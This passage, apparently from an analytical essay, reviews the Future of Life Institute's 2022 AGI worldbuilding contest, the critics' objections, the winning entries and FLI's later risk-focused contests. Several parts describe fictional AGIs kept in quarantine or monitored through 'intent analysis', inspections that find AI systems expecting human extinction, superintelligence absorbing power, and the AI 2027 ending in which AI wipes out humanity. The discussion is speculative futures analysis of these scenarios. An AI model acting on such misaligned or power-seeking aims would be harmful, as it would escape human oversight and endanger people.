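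Czynski said the elitist option was approximately right, except that no existing elite wanted such a future either, and that "propaganda" described the contest exactly. Czynski also denied that every good future must have an honest and attractive description in present-day language. Some halfway point might have such a description, but it could mislead people about where they would end up. For example, showing a Parisian the Paris Commune of 1871 on the day Napoleon fell would give a poor idea of the city's future, even if the Parisian approved.

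Czynski is right that nothing guarantees such a description. But this doesn't show that a particular account of 2045 is false, and an organisation that wants public support has to describe something. In a passage quoted in *Fun Theory*, a LessWrong page about what would make a future enjoyable, Yudkowsky warned that people may lose the motivation to work on the future if nobody can imagine one worth living in. Wagner pointed out that the essay about Franklin belonged to the same series, and read it as a caveat to mostly positive descriptions.

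*Visualizing Utopia*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, suggests presenting several utopias side by side to reduce the risk of misleading people. These would range from the present world with a few specific improvements, which sounds pleasant but not very inspiring, to a radical utopia, which sounds closer to perfect but also scarier. FLI's contest rules confined entrants to something near the familiar end of that range. Readers who saw only those worlds could easily mistake their familiarity for a conclusion the entrants had reached, when the rules had required it.

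### Unlikely stories and impossible ones

Kokotajlo agreed with Czynski that the contest could amount to propaganda if its constraints were unrealistic. Wagner replied that it mattered a great deal how unrealistic they were. If AGI had a 70% chance of ending in disaster and a 30% chance of any kind of good outcome, he thought a story about a good outcome would be perfectly fine. But a story about an outcome with a 0.001% chance might mislead people by making it seem much more likely than it was. His example of such an outcome was a communist revolution in the US that hurts few people, never produces a dictator and makes central planning work better than capitalism.

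This answers Czynski's suggestion that a hopeful story is dishonest because it is unlikely. But the 30% was the probability of any good outcome, and Wagner agreed that one meeting all of FLI's conditions was unlikely. If a tenth of good outcomes met them, the probability would be 3%, and each convenient assumption an entrant added would lower it further.

His other defence was that an unlikely story can describe a goal. He wrote that the business plan of every ambitious technology startup was once overly specific science fiction, and sketched a company that builds a private orbital rocket, then reusable ones, then a satellite internet network that pays for a colony on Mars. He would even look more kindly on the communist story if it worked out the most peaceful possible route, with a secure system of direct voting and a land tax to pay for public services.

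Those examples support Kokotajlo. The rocket company takes on extremely hard tasks but doesn't assume that gravity is weaker than it is. If it did, its plan would be useless even as a goal, because no amount of work could make it succeed. An entrant who assumes alignment is easy when it is hard makes the same kind of mistake. Kokotajlo had already said that difficult actions were fine, and after reading Wagner's reply he wrote that the two basically agreed.

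After seeing Kokotajlo's argument about background variables, Wagner edited his comment to call it a fair criticism. He expected the contest to encourage entrants to dismiss the alignment problem by saying "it turned out to be surprisingly easy". He didn't think this was devastating, since he saw a lot of value in working out what a good outcome might look like, and he suggested that FLI run another contest on how everything could go horribly wrong. Aguirre may have agreed with most of Wagner's comment before the edit, but he conceded much the same point in his own remark about agency and luck.

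Wagner thought the biggest risk of dishonesty was that entrants would avoid plausible futures that FLI wouldn't want to publish. An entrant might think the most plausible route to a peaceful 2045 was a small group at DeepMind secretly running the world with its AGI, but write about the US, the EU and China governing AI together in order to win. Kokotajlo's remedy wouldn't prevent this, because both stories could start from the same realistic assumptions about alignment and takeoff.

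## What the entrants and FLI did next

Before the entries were finished, some critics predicted that nobody could write a believable world within the rules. Czynski expected every future to look normal, and Daniel Kokotajlo expected many entrants to make alignment conveniently easy. Wagner said there were about 150 submissions, from which FLI chose 20 finalists. FLI said 352 people from 44 countries took part.

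Eight entries won the main prizes. Mako Yass, who lives in New Zealand and has a background in programming and analytic philosophy, came first with "To Light", also known as "Bridging Demonstration". Second prizes went to Jackson Wagner's entry on better government and to "Core Central", by seven Cambridge researchers. "Hall of Mirrors", by Michael Vassar and two teammates, won a third prize.

| Entry | How AGI exists for five years | Who holds power by 2045 | How people handle alignment |
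|---|---|---|---|
| "To Light" | Researchers hold strong AI back until they can make it safe | Humans and an AI that shares their goals | They inspect AI systems for signs of danger, then cooperate worldwide |
| "Core Central" | One AGI works through existing governments | States in name, but increasingly the AGI | They fund research early and monitor the AGI |
| Wagner's entry | A treaty limits the most capable systems | Reformed national governments | They merge the top labs but haven't finished the job |
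| "Hall of Mirrors" | One AGI stays in quarantine | China, and large companies in a weakened US | They contain the AGI without solving the problem |

### Getting through the five years

In *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, Wagner (2022) delayed the singularity with a treaty. In his timeline, governments start nationalising most of the leading AI labs in the 2030s, and militaries rush to adopt AI. In 2038, American and Chinese military systems around the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by advising their own side to deploy more aggressively. Each deployment prompts similar advice on the other side. For about a day both countries believe the other is invading, until high-level talks end the crisis. Wagner calls it the Flash Crash War, recalling the 2010 stock market crash, in which automated trading systems set each other off in a similar way.

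The war frightens leaders and the public into treating AI as the world's most urgent problem, even though the war isn't a failure of alignment. In 2040 the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords, which merge the top labs into one Alignment Project, nationalise chip factories and supercomputers, ban dangerous research and cap economic growth. By 2045 companies and individuals can use near-human AI through controlled online access. Some slightly superhuman AGIs, with strict limits on their capacity, are starting to work on medicine and AI safety, while the most advanced designs stay in secure labs.

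Under the Accords, outsiders can't easily get the chips, which deals with Czynski's objection that a second or third developer would soon build a less restrained AGI. But the world has to adopt the Accords in time, and in the story it does so only a few years before anyone discovers a truly superhuman design. Wagner also benefits from the vagueness Rohin Shah had pointed out, since near-human AI counts as AGI only under a loose definition.

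In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about "Hall of Mirrors", Vassar defined AGI strictly, as a system that beats any human at any task one can reasonably define. His world has only one, called Siren, which DeepMind keeps in quarantine. Siren makes music and has written books on a few carefully chosen topics, and even people who only hear the music go through screening and follow-up checks. Vassar thought that giving it any real influence would end the world almost immediately. His scenario includes an AGI that meets even Anna Yelizarova's demanding definition, but only by giving it almost nothing to do. Less general AI transforms society instead. It could in theory replace all white-collar workers, but most organisations keep their staff, who spend their days on office politics.

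The Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045*, written for its 2019 summit, assumed that people had managed AGI carefully enough to avoid individual agents far beyond human intellect. The 2022 rules didn't include that assumption, so Wagner and Vassar had to come up with reasons for a similar assumption.

In "Core Central", a single AGI runs from a supercomputer under Antarctica and directs a network of partly independent "cores" for different regions and public services. According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), most people rarely notice the cores and deal with friendlier AI avatars that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats. This resembles Kokotajlo's idea of an AGI that holds the real power but lets states continue to exist. The contest's first critic would have expected such a capable system to quickly build a better one, and it is less clear what prevents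 this.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about "To Light", Yass said he entered mainly because other people had called the requirements impossible. He thought they had a good point but saw holes in it. By 2045 in his world, an AI-designed medicine has wiped out most diseases and greatly extended life, people can transfer their minds into a stronger form, and some live in massive structures around the Sun. That world looks a lot like a singularity and nothing like 2022, so either the rules were looser than Czynski thought or the judges didn't enforce them strictly.

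### What happened to the great powers

The fourth rule, which required a balance between the US, the EU and China, fared worse. Only Wagner kept all three as the main powers and explained why they cooperated. His story begins with a Chinese campaign in 2024 to automate local government. It works so well that other countries copy it, and governments start competing to make better decisions. The US adopts a system called futarchy, in which Congress stops passing laws directly and instead sets an index of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Prediction markets estimate whether a proposed law would raise the index, and laws forecast to raise it pass automatically, subject to a few basic limits.

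Better government helps the powers see the danger, but they also need a reason to share control of AI. Wagner compared their position to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose fair rules because they don't know what place they will have in society. If things go well, the far future will be so strange that no country can say what winning would mean. The comparison is limited because leaders in 2040 would have a fair idea of which country had the best AI, and that country would have more to lose from a merger.

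By 2043 in "Core Central", every government has brought the AGI into its administration, because countries that do so can offer their people a better life. The timeline ends as countries prepare to vote on forming a single world government, so the balance of power lasts just long enough to meet the contest's requirement. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about this world, the entrants defended having one central AGI, arguing that two with slightly different values might fight, with humanity caught in between. They also acknowledged the risk of totalitarianism, and one of them still wasn't sure how he felt about the pressure on countries to join.

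In "Hall of Mirrors", Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are almost the only American organisations still capable of large-scale coordinated action. The dollar collapses in the 2030s, while China remains fairly well run. "To Light" gives every human an equal share of humanity's future resources and ends with control passing back and forth between people and an AI that shares their goals, so great powers have little role. Three of the four entries therefore avoided the balance of power more than they explained how it could last. This partly supports Czynski's view that AGI is incompatible with the present geopolitical order.

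### Where the luck went

None of the four entries dismissed alignment as a problem that had turned out to be easy. Yass expected AI systems to start pursuing their own goals quite abruptly, so his assumptions were close to those of the commenter who had planned to use Eliezer Yudkowsky's model. In his story, researchers inspect AI systems to find out what the systems expect to happen after release. If a system expects humans to go extinct, the shock persuades governments to form a worldwide alliance for safe AI.

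In a comment under Wagner's post about the finalists, Yass mentioned an appendix in which he examined his proposals more harshly. He expected misalignment by default because making a powerful problem-solver honest, passive or compassionate takes extra work that people didn't quite know how to do. He conceded that his inspection was not a reliable test of alignment, and said he had corrected his entry after accidentally implying that it was. He thought the inspection would still be useful if it sometimes produced evidence alarming enough to make governments act. The appendix also covered some of the grimmest risks, which he had thought it irresponsible to discuss in work aimed at the public. This gives some support to the worry that the contest's audience would get a milder picture than the entrants believed.

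"Core Central" came closest to what Kokotajlo had predicted. In it, funding for alignment rises sharply from the late 2020s, and humanity then safely builds AGI. Researchers use a technique called intent analysis to find out how a system plans to reach its goal before it acts. The entrants admitted on the podcast that nobody knows how to do this yet. An organisation with about 10,000 human staff watches over the AGI, but the entrants said it could only keep the system aligned and couldn't have aligned it in the first place.

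Three of the four entries also depend on a scare that is bad enough to unite the world but doesn't wreck it. In Wagner's entry the scare is the day-long war, in "Core Central" it is several runaway AI systems, and in Yass's it is the disturbing inspection results. Kokotajlo had counted such warning shots among his background variables. Yass's version is the most defensible because his researchers go looking for the warning, so it depends less on a convenient accident.

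Wagner found the other finalists less encouraging. He wrote in the Future of Life Institute thread that he was surprised by how dystopian many of the stories were. They worried mostly about giant corporations and the climate crisis, and he thought many contestants didn't realise that alignment was difficult. This was his impression rather than a count, and he was competing with the people he described. There were exceptions outside the four winners too. For example, dw2 answered the AGI safety question by describing a global safety project that was among the most challenging in human history.

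If Wagner was right, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that many entries would treat alignment as easy but was partly wrong about why. He expected entrants to choose convenient settings, while Wagner thought many didn't realize they were making a choice. Explaining the alignment problem to contestants, as Kokotajlo had suggested, would probably have helped these entrants most.

Another winning entry, by a team in Kenya, is a clearer case of a convenient setting. Its AGIs are "digital people", who might be naturally averse to improving themselves or unable to think above a fixed speed. Wagner pointed out that the story depends on such limits, because human-level AI might otherwise cause explosive growth. People could try to design AI this way, but they would not control whether the limits held.

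### How the winners judged their own stories

Wagner said he had played on "easy mode" mainly by making the spread of prediction markets and other new institutions look effortless and inevitable. He thought better government was achievable but a long shot that would take a lot of hard work, and he hoped the story would inspire people to do it. By Kokotajlo's standard this is a fairly small offence, since people can attempt to reform a government, though they might be wrong to try. One reader replied with a 2021 essay in which Vaintrob advised effective altruists not to spend resources on promoting futarchy.

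When Wagner posted his entry on LessWrong and the EA Forum, he ended by describing the contest as a request for the most realistic story possible under unrealistic constraints. He wrote that nobody should cite his entry, or anyone else's, as a sign that alignment would work itself out. He thought even the capable and cooperative world he had imagined might be more likely than not to fail at building safe superintelligence on a short schedule.

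Vassar, the entrant who called the fast but safe arrival of AGI in his own story "extremely contrived", was blunter. He thought it more than 70% likely, and maybe more than 80%, that the society he described would fall apart well before reaching the point shown in the story. He had allowed several pieces of surprising good luck but tried to avoid any with a probability below about 10%. This rule is sensible for each assumption, but the combination can still be very unlikely. Five independent assumptions at 10% each have a joint probability of 0.001%, which was Wagner's example of a story so improbable that it might mislead people.

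Vassar also described leaving out an event he considered realistic. He had wanted to include a 2032 American election in which blatant fraud makes a comedian president, but he believed his teammate Matija Franklin found it too political. Wagner had worried that entrants would leave out plausible events to suit FLI, but here the pressure came from a teammate, and the event wasn't about AI.

### The podcast and the later contests

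FLI released *Imagine A World*, its podcast about the winning worlds, in 2023. The interviews were sometimes more informative than FLI's general disclaimer that it wasn't endorsing the ideas. The "Hall of Mirrors" episode opens with Vassar's remark about how contrived his story was, so listeners heard within a minute that he didn't expect things to go that way. Kokotajlo had wanted the audience to get this kind of warning, but whether they got one depended on what each guest said.

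Unsigned notes from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, summarise "To Light", "Core Central" and Wagner's entry. The writer was looking for ideas but found the exercise less helpful than expected, and gave up trying to understand what the core in "Core Central" was.

During the original argument, Anthony Aguirre had called the contest "just step 1 in a bigger program" that would include other sets of constraints. FLI doesn't seem to have held a second worldbuilding contest with different ground rules. It did run other creative contests, but these were about danger. *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) offered a grand prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000 for educational work on the risks of superintelligence, and drew more than 180 submissions. Its brief asked entrants to explain what superintelligence is and how it might "threaten humanity", and to stay grounded in existing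 research. This was close to Wagner's suggestion that FLI hold a contest on how everything could go horribly wrong.

In 2025 FLI held another contest, for work on AI risk, named after Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building AGI and superintelligence. FLI's worldbuilding contest page now links to a later study by Aguirre, *Control Inversion*, which argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who build them. If so, the governments in "Core Central" made a serious mistake when they handed their administration to an AGI. FLI still wanted good futures with AI, but it had become much less willing to include superintelligence in them.

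One commenter had hoped FLI would publish a retrospective in the summer of 2022, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Its page about the finished contest gives the number of participants and links to the winners, but doesn't assess the criticisms or identify any policy that came out of the entries.

### Kokotajlo's own scenario

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. They wrote it one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, and the result was a race that ended with AI wiping out humanity. To show how things might go better, they then wrote a second ending from roughly the same premises, in which the leading company slows down after finding signs that its AI is misaligned.

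The method largely follows Kokotajlo's 2022 advice to start from realistic conditions. In the hopeful ending, though, slowing down saves the world only because researchers then align a much more capable AI within months. The difficulty of alignment is a background variable, so even Kokotajlo's hopeful ending needed some luck. But he and his co-authors told readers that their technical assumptions about alignment were optimistic, and they published the disaster beside the happier version. They also said they didn't endorse many of the actions in the hopeful ending. That ending leaves a small committee of officials and executives in control of superintelligence, which would have been hard to fit into FLI's rules.
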